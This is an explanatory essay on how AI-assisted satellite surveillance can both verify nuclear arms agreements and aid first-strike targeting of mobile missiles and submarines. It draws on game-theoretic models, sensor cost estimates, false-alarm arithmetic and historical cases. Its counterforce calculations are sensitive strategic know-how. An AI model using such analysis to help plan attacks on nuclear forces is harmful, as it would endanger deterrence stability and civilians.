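# When AI Surveillance Reassures Rivals and When It Helps a First Strike

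## Why the same information can reassure or threaten

Nuclear-armed states watch each other's weapons to check that rivals are keeping their agreements and to know what to hit if there is a war. Largely the same satellites and analysts do both jobs. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes both easier because it can search far more images than people have time for.

Russia and the United States own nearly 90 per cent of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear weapons, according to *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), a report by a Princeton physicist and an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists. New START, the last treaty limiting those two arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It was also the last binding arrangement under which the two governments showed each other their strategic forces (Rakotoarimanga, 2026, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*).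 Each side now learns about the other mostly through its own sensors.

### Basic terms

A *first strike* is an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. It depends on *counterforce targeting*, which means aiming at weapons and their command systems rather than cities. A state can plan counterforce attacks without intending to strike first, but its rival cannot easily tell, because the target list looks much the same either way.

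A country deters a first strike with its *second-strike force*, the nuclear weapons that would survive the attack and could be used to retaliate. Morić and Korda assume that the United States and Russia both have one today, and conclude that neither would gain a real advantage from building more weapons.

Weapons survive in different ways. Depth and concrete protect a missile in a silo, up to a point, but its location is known because satellites can hardly miss the construction of many silos. A *mobile launcher*, a vehicle that carries and fires a missile, survives by moving and hiding. So does a submarine, whose deterrent value depends on how hard it is to detect, according to a paper from the AI company OpenAI. An accurate picture of a silo field therefore gives an attacker little new information, while an accurate and recent picture of a mobile launcher may provide the one piece of information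 the attacker lacks.

*Verification* means checking whether a state keeps an agreement and judging what the evidence shows. Judgment is necessary because the evidence is never complete. Morić and Korda write that perfect verification does not exist and that on-site inspections rarely uncover a direct violation. They regard a refusal to cooperate or explain as the better sign that something is wrong.

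A *confidence-building measure* is an agreed step, such as a notification or an observation flight, meant to reduce fear of attack. It need not limit any weapon. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a workshop proceedings, includes observation and verification among such measures but warns that they seldom bring full transparency, because states do not like to reveal all they have.

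For most of the nuclear age, verification has relied on *national technical means*: a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, used without the other side's help. The term is a diplomatic name for what Morić and Korda define simply as a state's intelligence-gathering capabilities. In 1972 Richard Helms, then head of US intelligence, called the photographic satellite "the primary means of verification for SALT", the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks with the Soviet Union, according to lecture slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste. The United States was already using these satellites for spying before the talks and continued to do so afterwards.

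### What the satellites record, and what AI does with it

An optical satellite photographs reflected sunlight, so it needs daylight and a clear sky. The main measure of its quality is resolution, roughly the width of ground that one pixel covers. According to the US rating scales that Morić and Korda use, at 2.5 to 4.5 metres an analyst can make out the vehicles and equipment that load a missile silo, and at 1.2 to 2.5 metres can tell that the silo's door is open. Good commercial images now reach about 30 centimetres.

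A radar satellite uses *synthetic aperture radar*, which sends out microwave pulses and builds an image from the echoes. It works at night and through cloud, and metal objects such as trucks, cranes and aircraft stand out. Analysts often use radar and optical satellites together. According to The Cipher Brief, a security news site, radar satellites usually monitor an area all the time, and an optical satellite takes a closer look when something unusual turns up.

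When there are too many images for people to read, AI can do three jobs. Detection finds places in an image that seem to contain an object of interest. Classification assigns the object to a type, such as bomber or transport plane. Change detection compares two passes over the same ground and marks what has moved. Morić and Korda show all three on 2020 radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base in the Ryazan region, where an algorithm picked out the aircraft and helicopters, sorted them by type, and showed which had moved between passes.

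This surveillance is not inherently hostile. *Using emerging technology for escalation management*, an article on the academic blog The Loop, proposes comparing the nuclear threats Russia has made since its 2022 invasion of Ukraine with optical and radar images of what its forces are doing. A threat is less alarming if the warheads stay in storage. Without such information, military planners tend to assume the worst.

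For each object, a detector typically gives a position, a label and a score for how likely the label is to be right. A state can add up the labels to get the count a treaty needs, or keep the positions and the time of the image as the beginning of a target list. Both come from the same run of the same software, and the watched state cannot see which one the other side has kept.

### A model of the trade-off

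The *transparency–security trade-off* is the problem that information proving a state's compliance may also help the state watching it to attack. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) analyzed it formally in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They ask why rivals seldom agree to do without arms, even though arms are expensive and the rivals could divide the savings. They think the usual explanation, fear of cheating, is insufficient because a state that intends to comply can always prove it by letting the other side inspect. They conclude that something must make inspection dangerous.

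In the model, two states, A and B, bargain over disputed stakes worth 1 in each period. B may arm in secret, and A watches for this. Each period, A either takes a costly action against B or offers a division of the stakes. B decides whether to be open or closed to monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to try to arm. The costly action can be an invasion, limited strikes, sanctions, or an arms build-up by A. "War" is shorthand for all of these, though in the nuclear case the most relevant one is a first strike.

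The symbols below are Coe and Vaynman's, with words in place of their subscripts.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | How much a state values the next period compared with this one (less than 1) |
| 1/(1 − δ) | Value of the stakes over all periods, if nobody spends anything on arming or war |
| k | What one attempt to arm costs B |
| λ | Chance that one attempt succeeds |
| τ(closed), τ(open) | Chance that A detects an attempt when B is closed, or open, to monitoring |
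| Wᴬ(closed), Wᴬ(open) | What A gets from war when B is closed, or open; Wᴮ likewise for B |
| Wᴮ(armed) | What B gets from war once it has armed |
| Vᴬ(closed), Vᴮ(closed) | What each side gets with no deal and B closed |
| Vᴬ(punish), Vᴮ(punish) | What each side gets after A catches B cheating |
| S | The surplus from a deal: 1/(1 − δ) − Vᴬ(punish) − Vᴮ(punish) |

The punishment depends on A's best option at the time. If A would gain more from war against an open B than from going back to having no deal, A goes to war, and the punishment values are Wᴬ(open) and Wᴮ(open). Otherwise the deal lapses, and the values are Vᴬ(closed) and Vᴮ(closed).

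The whole argument assumes that Wᴬ(open) is at least as large as Wᴬ(closed). In other words, if B opens up, A never becomes weaker in a war with B and may become stronger, because inspectors may include spies and overhead pictures may expose B's weak points.

Without a deal, B stays closed and arms, and A either tolerates this or responds with war or arms of its own. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman note that B stays closed only because openness would weaken it in a fight, not to hide its arming, which A already knows about in this situation. Morić and Korda, by contrast, see refusal to cooperate as a sign of cheating. Both views can be right, but about different situations. Blocking a check that a state has already accepted is reason for suspicion, whereas a state that never accepted the checks may simply be afraid.

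Sometimes A's own satellites and spies are good enough, and the two can make a deal with B still closed. When they are not, only an "open deal" will do, and for that Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 3 requires two inequalities to hold. One of them stops B from cheating in secret; call it the transparency condition:

δ × [λ + τ(open) × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ −k + δ × λ × [Wᴮ(armed) − Vᴮ(punish)]

The right side is B's expected gain from arming, minus the cost of trying. The left side is B's expected loss. S is the largest reward A can offer B for honesty, and the square bracket is the chance that B forfeits it after one secret attempt to arm. B forfeits it if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if the attempt fails and A detects it.

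The inequality comes from comparing B's two futures. Let D be B's future value from keeping the deal. B complies if δ × D is at least as large as

−k + δ × [λ × Wᴮ(armed) + (1 − λ) × (τ(open) × Vᴮ(punish) + (1 − τ(open)) × D)]

Collecting the terms in D and giving B the largest share A would concede yields the transparency condition. Greater openness raises τ(open), which makes cheating less attractive. If A would respond to cheating with war, S is the value that the war would destroy, so a deal is harder to sustain when war would destroy little.

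The other inequality, the security condition, concerns open betrayal by either side:

1 + δ × Wᴬ(open) − k + δ × [λ × Wᴮ(armed) + (1 − λ) × Vᴮ(closed)] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here Wᴬ(open) is what A would get by exploiting B's openness and going to war. The terms from −k onwards are what B would get by shutting the inspectors out and arming in plain view. The 1 is there because B can do this only after accepting A's offer for the current period, so that period's stakes count in full. If these two payoffs add up to more than the total there is to share, no division of the stakes can keep both sides in the deal.

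The transparency condition sets a minimum level of openness, below which B would cheat, and the security condition sets a maximum, above which A would rather attack. A deal exists only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

### An invented example

Some made-up numbers show how the two limits interact. Let t be the degree of openness, measured as the probability of detecting cheating. Suppose A values the deal at 6 and B will comply only if t is at least 0.6.

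Suppose war is worth 4 + 2t to A, where t is the level of openness. War is then worth 5.2 to A at t = 0.6 and 6 at t = 1, which is still no more than the deal is worth. Any level of openness from 0.6 to 1 works.

In the second version of the example, each increase in openness reveals more militarily useful information, so A's value from war is 4 + 5t. At t = 0.4, war is worth 6 to A, the same as the deal, so openness must stay below 0.4 for A to clearly prefer the deal. But B will cheat unless t is at least 0.6, where war is worth 7 to A, so no deal is possible. The break-even slope is 2 divided by 0.6, or about 3.3. At any steeper slope, the openness needed to keep B from cheating is enough to make A prefer war. The only change from the first version is that openness is more useful to an attacker. B's temptation to cheat and the value of the deal are the same, and neither side has become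 more aggressive.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that if openness had no effect on the outcome of a war, a deal would always be possible, no matter how strongly B was tempted to cheat or how slowly A could react. Even imperfect monitoring would be enough. In their account, deals fail because openness leaks useful secrets, and mistrust alone would not prevent one.

How much a state risks by admitting inspectors depends on what is being limited and where it is located. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the nuclear material for bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants, which inspectors can watch without going near much else. Making the bombs is quick and needs little space, so a state could do it at any of many military bases, and inspectors would have to visit those bases. A country with a free press and civilian-run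 plants also has less to lose from inspections than one where the army runs the factories and guards the regime.

### How well history fits

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their largest warships without providing for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so foreign spies were almost certain to notice. The same governments could not agree on limits for armies and air forces, which could not be checked without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman found in the cabinet papers that Britain resisted inspectors because some of its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the Admiralty thought this tolerable only while other countries did not know. Part of the worry was that France, a friendly power, might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

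Cold War evidence supports the same conclusion. A freeze on missile numbers failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I agreement succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to satellites, which had by then become good enough to verify compliance on their own. They also use Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors in the 1990s as a case.

The cases are varied, and the archival quotations show officials reasoning explicitly about the trade-off. But its severity is known mainly from what those officials said, and officials have their own reasons for disliking inspections. Coe and Vaynman describe how the Soviet leadership dropped its old opposition to missile inspections in the 1980s, after concluding that the military's objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting military power. The trade-off can be real or a pretext, and a negotiator on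 the other side will often be unable to tell which.

### Better monitoring, better spying

Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that technology that improves monitoring does not always make arms control easier, because it can also improve espionage. When it does, transparency makes the monitored state less secure. Monitoring might reveal "other capabilities or targets", according to the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a notice for a seminar she gave at Harvard.

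Vaynman proposes judging a new technology by its effect on three things: what a state can monitor on its own, how easily the watched state can hide (concealment), and what she calls demonstrable control over information. The last term means, roughly, whether the watcher can show that it has taken only what the agreement allows.

AI helps when it raises detection without anyone's cooperation. If A's own satellites, with software to read the images, reach the 0.6 in the example, B doesn't have to open anything, and the two can make a deal like SALT I. AI can also help inside an open deal if it allows a reliable count from fewer or coarser pictures than a human analyst would need. But it hurts when it extracts more military value from each look. Images that once gave a count of launchers could, with enough computing, also show which roads the launchers take, how long they stay out, and which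 ones are always under repair. In the example, this changes 4 + 2t to 4 + 5t.

Surveillance also weakens a state's control over its information, because images can be stored and analyzed again later. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that a watched party must consider what a rival could infer from stored data with future systems, as well as what it can infer today. Daley is writing about a possible agreement between the United States and China to monitor the training of large AI models, but the reasoning also applies to surveillance images. Fear of such inferences leads the watched state to share less, which leaves more doubt about compliance, so the watcher asks for more. A technically stronger monitor can therefore leave less room for agreement. Daley offers no measurements to support this argument, and the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

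Sensors that can find hidden launchers raise Wᴬ(closed), the value of war to A when B has opened nothing. Coe and Vaynman's model can express this problem, but they do not dwell on it, and they list better sensors among the things that should ease the trade-off, since a state that can verify alone needs no inspectors. According to the appendix to their article, war or an arms race follows without a deal when Wᴬ(closed) and Vᴮ(closed) together exceed what peace would be worth after the expected cost of B's arming. Other things equal, a better search for launchers brings the sum closer to that threshold. Suppose, in the example, that AI applied to A's own satellite images lifts the starting value of war from 4 to 5.5. Even on the gentle slope of 2t, openness can then go no higher than 0.25, which rules out the deal. B cannot protect itself by refusing inspectors, because the danger comes from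 A's own satellite images. Better sensors therefore seem to ease the trade-off only if they improve A's ability to count B's weapons more than its ability to target them.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, A never receives a *false alarm*, a detection of something that is not there, so the signal never shows B trying to arm when it has not. Coe and Vaynman argue in a footnote that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results in kind, though a higher rate would make a deal harder to sustain because an honest state might be punished anyway. The assumption is probably fair for a human inspector at a known factory, but it is much stronger for software searching a whole country, since an ordinary truck can look a good deal like a missile launcher from above. False alarms also affect the two uses of surveillance differently. Under a treaty they lead to false accusations,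 while in an attack they would lead the attacker to waste warheads on trucks, which gives it a reason to hesitate.

The other simplification is to treat openness as a single quantity. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that it has many parts, such as the frequency of inspections, the sites inspectors may enter and the number of overflights. They argue that letting the two sides bargain over the degree of openness would not change the main finding, because under some conditions no degree would work. That holds as long as detection and military advantage rise together. They need not rise together in practice, because negotiators can separately set how recent, precise and broad the information is, and can choose who holds it. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that would see everything and report only whether the state is complying, provided both sides trust it and neither can penetrate it.

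A count of mobile launchers at their home base, released a month late and without coordinates, would still reveal a build-up that takes years, but the launchers could be anywhere by the time the count came out. In the model, τ(open) stays high and Wᴬ(open) hardly changes. A report on fixed silos could even include coordinates, because the other side already has them.

Delayed reporting does not work for every violation, though. Morić and Korda cite an estimate from 2000 that loading a large Russian missile into its silo took about 12 hours. A state that wants to catch the loading needs images more often than every 12 hours, and a monthly report would arrive long after the work was finished.

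## The AI search for mobile missiles and submarines

Russia and China carry part of their second-strike forces on trucks, while the United States, Britain and France rely on submarines. An attacker that finds a truck or a submarine can destroy it fairly easily. For about ten years, strategists have argued over whether AI, combined with better sensors, will make it possible to find both.

### Why some analysts think hiding will fail

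American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the best-known version of the case in 2017. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of their journal article, describes three ways to protect a nuclear force: harden it, hide it, or build so much of it that some will survive. They think all three have weakened. A warhead from a US submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance today. Arsenals have shrunk since the Cold War, which leaves an attacker fewer targets. Hiding has weakened least. The US-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, but Lieber and Press argue that radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, with faster links to commanders, have since improved the odds of finding such missiles.

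Their evidence on mobile launchers comes largely from North Korea, where they mapped the share of the road network that sensors could cover. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, notes that they admit in a footnote that the result does not apply to countries as big as Russia or China. He accepts the trend they describe but thinks their account could lead readers to overestimate how exposed launchers are.

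In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, Press (2023) updates the argument for AI. He argues that AI can pick out hidden and moving targets from background noise, and that more data and faster processors will make it harder to fool. He criticises sceptics for testing each new sensor alone. In the Cold War, he writes, the United States combined many sensors and spent years of peacetime learning how Soviet crews operated. He concedes that nobody outside a few Pentagon offices can measure the balance at any given moment, so his claim about the direction of change, though plausible, is hard to check.

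Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. *The Standstill Conundrum* (Gottemoeller, 2021) is named for a situation in which states can no longer count on being able to retaliate because they can no longer hide their weapons. Lieber and Press expect the strongest countries to increase their lead over the weaker ones, but Gottemoeller expects the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to lose their concealment at about the same time, 20 or 25 years after she wrote, because they are all competing for the same sensors and software.

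Gottemoeller suggests that this equal exposure might even be stabilising, but it is hard to see why. If each side could destroy the other's forces by striking first, each would have a reason to hurry, and she expects that all the weapons would have to be kept on high alert. She bases her dates on judgment rather than calculation. She also grants that an attacker would find it extremely hard, and perhaps impossible, to hit many launchers while they are moving.

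### How quickly a sighting goes stale

Much of that difficulty is a matter of time. Suppose a satellite spots a launcher that can drive at 30 kilometres an hour. The launcher may then be anywhere within a circle whose radius is its speed multiplied by the time since the sighting:

area = π × (speed × time)²

| Age of the sighting | Farthest the launcher can have gone | Area to search |
|---|---|---|
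| 10 minutes | 5 km | about 79 km² |
| 30 minutes | 15 km | about 707 km² |
| 2 hours | 60 km | about 11,300 km² |
| 24 hours | 720 km | about 1.6 million km² |

The search area grows with the square of the time since the sighting, so a sighting 12 times as old leaves 144 times as much ground to search. The circle is an upper limit, since rivers, hills and the road network restrict a heavy vehicle. A launcher that must stay on one road would be somewhere along 10 kilometres of it after ten minutes, and 120 kilometres after two hours.

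Even if an attacker knows exactly where a mobile launcher is, the launcher can move before the missiles arrive. Long-range missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to reach their targets, according to Fetter and Sankaran (2024) in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*. In that time, a launcher travelling at 30 kilometres an hour could reach any point in an area of about 310 to 1,260 square kilometres. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that covering the whole area where the launcher could be would take up to a dozen warheads if it is confined to one road, and at least several dozen if it can use several roads or leave them. Attacking 100 launchers that can move this freely would take several thousand warheads, more than the 1,550 that New START allowed each side to deploy. Alternatively, the attacker could send new coordinates to its missiles in flight, but the United States has so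 far refused to build nuclear missiles that accept such messages because an enemy might interfere with them.

Counting launchers for a treaty does not require tracking their movements, because moving them does not change the total. The inspecting side needs images taken close together in time, so that it does not count the same launcher twice in different places, but it can examine those images days later.

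### The cost of watching all the time

A state would have to watch mobile launchers almost continuously to attack them on the move. Optical satellites cannot do that, because land is both sunlit and free of cloud only about 30 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather at two US submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that a satellite could have seen all four at once less than 1 per cent of the time.

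Radar satellites avoid this problem but cost more. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 large radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers. The system would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to run for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time.

Satellites have since become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. By Fetter and Sankaran's figures, each surveys about a hundredth as much ground as one of the large satellites in the 2007 study. Matching the 21 large ones would take around 2,100 small ones, which would cost less than the large ones, at $10 billion to $21 billion before launch and running costs. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of small satellites could keep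 the Earth's surface under persistent watch.

In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, MacDonald simulated both the satellites and the attacks they would guide. He found that tracking launchers would take 50 or more radar satellites and cost on the order of a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap or already available countermeasures could defeat the system. The estimates differ because they assume different satellites and different standards of tracking, and no one has shown that either system would work.

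The newest counterargument is that AI will bring these costs down. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. Costs of a few hundred billion dollars would then fall to a few tens of billions. He argues that deterrence has lasted because a disarming attack cost too much, and that no law of physics rules one out. If an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 and the rival has no such AI, the defender spends only a tenth as much.

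Pimpale's figures support only part of the tenfold cut. At two US rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales for another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI made all of that work free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the cut would have to come from production. Pimpale argues that it could, because design and testing also make up much of a component's price. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to tell which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand.

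The argument also depends on one country staying well ahead in AI. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of Pimpale's essay, puts the US lead over China at about seven months and says it could easily reverse. Pimpale estimates that turning a sufficient lead into a working first-strike force would take two to five years. If the lead were only seven months, the rival would have similar AI long before the satellites and interceptors were ready, and could use it to make cheaper decoys.

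### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even with continuous images, the searcher would still have to recognise the launchers in them. Suppose 100 launchers are on the roads among 100,000 similar trucks, and a detector marks 95 per cent of the launchers but also wrongly marks 1 per cent of the trucks. It will mark 95 launchers and 1,000 trucks, so only about 9 per cent of its detections will be launchers.

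A detector that never missed a launcher would hardly improve this, since only 100 of its 1,100 detections, or about 9 per cent, would be real. The false-alarm rate has to fall. At 0.1 per cent, there would be 100 false alarms, and about half the detections would be real. In a harsher case from Fetter and Sankaran, a false-alarm rate of only 0.01 per cent could still produce about 100 false targets for each true one. That implies roughly a million other vehicles for every launcher, which is possible if the search covers all the traffic in a large country.

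Press's point about combining sensors has some merit. If a second sensor had the same error rates, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, an attacker could keep only the vehicles that both had marked. That would leave about 90 launchers and 10 trucks, so 90 per cent of the targets would be real. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a truck that resembles a launcher on one radar will probably resemble one on the next. Requiring both sensors to mark a vehicle would also miss about 10 launchers, compared with 5 for one sensor alone.

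For a first strike, the launchers that escape matter most. If the detector finds each of 100 launchers with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others, the chance that it finds them all is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. Press thinks missile defences might stop the missiles fired by a few surviving launchers. Pimpale calls today's defences "grossly inadequate" but expects AI to make much larger ones affordable.

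Strategists disagree about how much a few surviving nuclear weapons would deter an attack. In Press's account, optimists think even a small chance of losing a city or two will stop most leaders from attacking. Pessimists reply that deterrence also has to work against a leader who is desperate or already at war. Nearly all nuclear-armed states have taken the pessimists' view when planning their own forces. They are therefore likely to react when they lose confidence that their weapons can stay hidden, which may be long before any attacker could succeed.

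An opponent can also try to raise the error rate. Fetter and Sankaran describe research in which small changes to an image, some too slight for a person to notice, made a classifier misidentify it. The altered images often fooled other classifiers too, so an opponent need not know how the software works. They also cite a US Air Force experiment in which a targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time while reporting 90 per cent success. Its developers had trained it on a single missile seen at a slant, and it failed when they tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above.

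That result dates from 2021, and image recognition has improved a great deal since, but testing is still difficult. A rival will not show all its wartime decoys in peacetime, so an attacker cannot learn the true error rate beforehand. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up in flight in a way that confused the US Patriot defence system. Its engineers made 11 changes to the software before it worked, but a nuclear attacker would not have time to make even one.

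Treaty inspectors could tolerate the same detector's false alarms more easily, because they can spend weeks checking doubtful vehicles against later images and can ask the other government to explain. A false alarm takes up their time and may lead to an awkward conversation with that government.

### Launchers at their bases

The detector's results are much more reliable when the launchers are in their bases. Suppose the same 100 launchers sit in ten known bases, each with 50 other large trucks. The detector now marks 95 launchers and only 5 trucks, so 95 per cent of its detections are real. The software is the same, but there are now only 500 trucks it could confuse with launchers, instead of 100,000. The search area is also smaller, covering only a few parking areas and sheds.

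According to Pimpale, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime and disperse them when they raise their alert level. A surprise attack in peacetime would therefore hardly need the elaborate tracking described above, which matters once the launchers have dispersed. Most of the public debate is about the harder problem of finding dispersed launchers, which probably makes mobile missiles sound safer than they are in peacetime.

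Bases are also the easiest place to count launchers for a treaty. A monthly total released late is of little use to an attacker, but live monitoring of the gates would show which launchers were inside. It could calm a crisis by showing that the missiles had not moved. But Fetter and Sankaran warn that a state able to see a rival preparing to disperse its forces may think it has a last chance to destroy them, and may take it if it believes war is coming.

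A Chinese view from 2007 falls between the two camps. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li doubted that a proposed US radar system could persistently follow China's DF-31 missiles if China took fairly simple countermeasures. But because the US arsenal was so large, he did not conclude that the missiles were safe. He judged that neither country could be fully confident of an advantage.

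### Submarines

A submarine moves more slowly than a truck but has a far larger area to move in. A day after its last sighting, a submarine travelling at 5 knots (about 9 kilometres an hour) could be anywhere within about 155,000 square kilometres. Submarines are much easier to count than to find, because they return to port and can be counted there without anyone knowing where they patrol.

Pimpale suggests that large numbers of radar satellites could find submarines by their surface wakes, with help from laser-carrying satellites and underwater drones. Fetter and Sankaran doubt the wake method. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres leaves no detectable waves.

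Gottemoeller had long doubted that anyone could make the oceans transparent, but began to wonder whether it might be possible with quantum sensors, which use atoms or tiny circuits to measure very weak magnetic fields. Fetter and Sankaran write that an ordinary magnetic sensor can detect a missile submarine a few hundred metres away, and that a quantum sensor at the theoretical limit might reach 10 kilometres. Natural variations in the Earth's field would make even that range hard to achieve. A sensor with a 10-kilometre range covers about 314 square kilometres, so watching 10 million square kilometres of ocean at once would take about 32,000 sensors.

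The Cold War record is more worrying than these figures. During parts of the Cold War, the United States was trailing every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and the Soviet Union often did not know how exposed its fleet was. Press calls submarines "fail-deadly" because a navy can lose its safest weapons without knowing it. Ludvik replies that secrecy hides how vulnerable submarines are now, so such evidence can only show how vulnerable they were in the past.

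Overall, the technical studies suggest that countries hiding mobile missiles and submarines have the advantage over those searching for them, at least among the major powers. Glaser (2025), in *The End of MAD?*, introduces a set of articles on launchers, submarines, command systems and missile defence, and concludes that US prospects of limiting the damage from retaliation are "poor and declining". The case that AI search endangers these forces is stronger for small countries with few roads, and for any country that keeps its launchers at base.

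### Maven in the 2026 Iran war

AI-assisted targeting has already worked quickly in war against an enemy without nuclear weapons. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to find targets in drone footage from Iraq and Syria. By the time the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven had become a much broader targeting system, supplied by the software company Palantir. Newsweek reported in November 2026, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

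One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so Maven's role in the strike is still unsettled.

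The total of 1,000 targets is good evidence that software can speed up the work between receiving information and ordering an attack. It is weak evidence about whether software can find hidden launchers, because the total does not separate moving targets from buildings whose positions planners had known for years. If the officials are right about Minab, the case also shows that faster processing does not update old information, such as who is using a building.

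KEI, a Washington institute that studies Korea, points out in *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* (2026) that Iran was still able to strike back. A nuclear first strike has to succeed at once, so the attacker can't return the next day for what it missed, as an air force can. KEI expects North Korea to conclude from the war that it should bury and disperse its missiles, and warns that the war may also make North Korea readier to use nuclear weapons early.

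### How the hunted side can respond

A state that fears for its launchers can hide them better, and AI can help with this too, for example by generating large numbers of false radio signals to hide the real ones. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary goods lorry from the outside. Fetter and Sankaran think no satellite image could have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads. This kind of disguise makes a first strike harder without directly threatening anyone, but it would also have made the missiles almost impossible to count from above. A state can therefore protect itself from attack and still leave its rival unsure whether it is cheating.

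Dispersal quickly enlarges the search area. Routine patrols signal little, but if launchers leave base only in a crisis, the other side may take the movement as preparation for an attack. Press sees some value in a visible alert because it protects the weapons and shows the rival that the government is worried, though he accepts that it can also escalate the crisis.

Building more weapons gives an attacker more targets to find. Lieber and Press go further and argue that cutting arsenals can now be dangerous. In the Cold War, an agreement that removed nuclear missiles removed both targets and the weapons needed to hit them. Accurate conventional missiles can now hit some of those targets, and a nuclear treaty does not limit them. But a rival that sees an arsenal growing cannot tell whether it is meant to survive an attack or to carry one out, so the rival may build more in turn. Press himself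 prefers a modest force that mixes mobile and hardened weapons, because an attacker would have to solve several different problems at once.

The most dangerous response is launch on warning, firing missiles when sensors indicate an attack but before any warhead has landed. It needs no new weapons and makes hidden launchers less important, but it leaves very little time to check whether the warning is real. In one case Fetter and Sankaran analyze, a US president would have about 14 minutes to decide after radar had confirmed a Russian ballistic missile attack. A state can adopt this policy just because it believes its launchers are exposed, so a mistaken belief about AI surveillance could raise the risk of war as much as a correct one.

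Pimpale adds that a state falling behind might target its rival's AI directly, by disrupting chip supplies or sabotaging model training. He thinks physical attacks on data centres would probably start a war.

Negotiation could spare states some of these choices. Gottemoeller proposes that nuclear powers promise not to target each other's second-strike forces, and back the promise with exchanges of information and perhaps limits on weapons. States could not check the promise alone, because they cannot inspect a rival's target list. A limit on the number of surveillance satellites would be easier to check. Pimpale mentions such a limit but sees no reason why the leading country would agree to it. Gottemoeller instead suggests protecting the new sensors by extending the old promise not to interfere with national technical means to cover them, because negotiators will need them to check future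 agreements.

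## Open Skies: agreed flights with limited cameras

Rivals can also watch each other by agreement. Under the Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992, member countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, with cameras no sharper than the treaty allows. The idea dates from 1955, when Soviet leaders rejected it as a form of spying. Within a few years, a senior American adviser privately warned that inspection could help an attacker.

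### Eisenhower's proposal and the Soviet objection

US President Dwight Eisenhower made the proposal at a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955. In *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, Eisenhower (1955) offered the Soviet Union a two-step exchange. Each country would give the other a complete blueprint of its military establishments, then let the other photograph its territory from the air and take the pictures home. He set no limit on the number of flights or the quality of the cameras. He admitted that no known method of inspection could guarantee the elimination of nuclear weapons, so he aimed more narrowly to guard against a great surprise attack.

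The Soviet answer, given the same day at the buffet, was "100 percent negative", according to Bohlen (1955), *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, said the flights would only help the two intelligence services confirm the fragmentary information they already had. He wanted to reduce armaments, which the plan would not do. A week later, Eisenhower told his advisers that Khrushchev had also called the plan impractical and mainly propaganda, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955).

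Eisenhower then told Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that during the war Zhukov would surely have given many roubles for good aerial photographs of enemy positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower replied that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both countries that no surprise attack was coming. Both points hold, because a photograph taken in peacetime stays useful in war if its subject cannot move. In 1955, nuclear weapons were carried by aircraft, which an attacker could hit at their bases.

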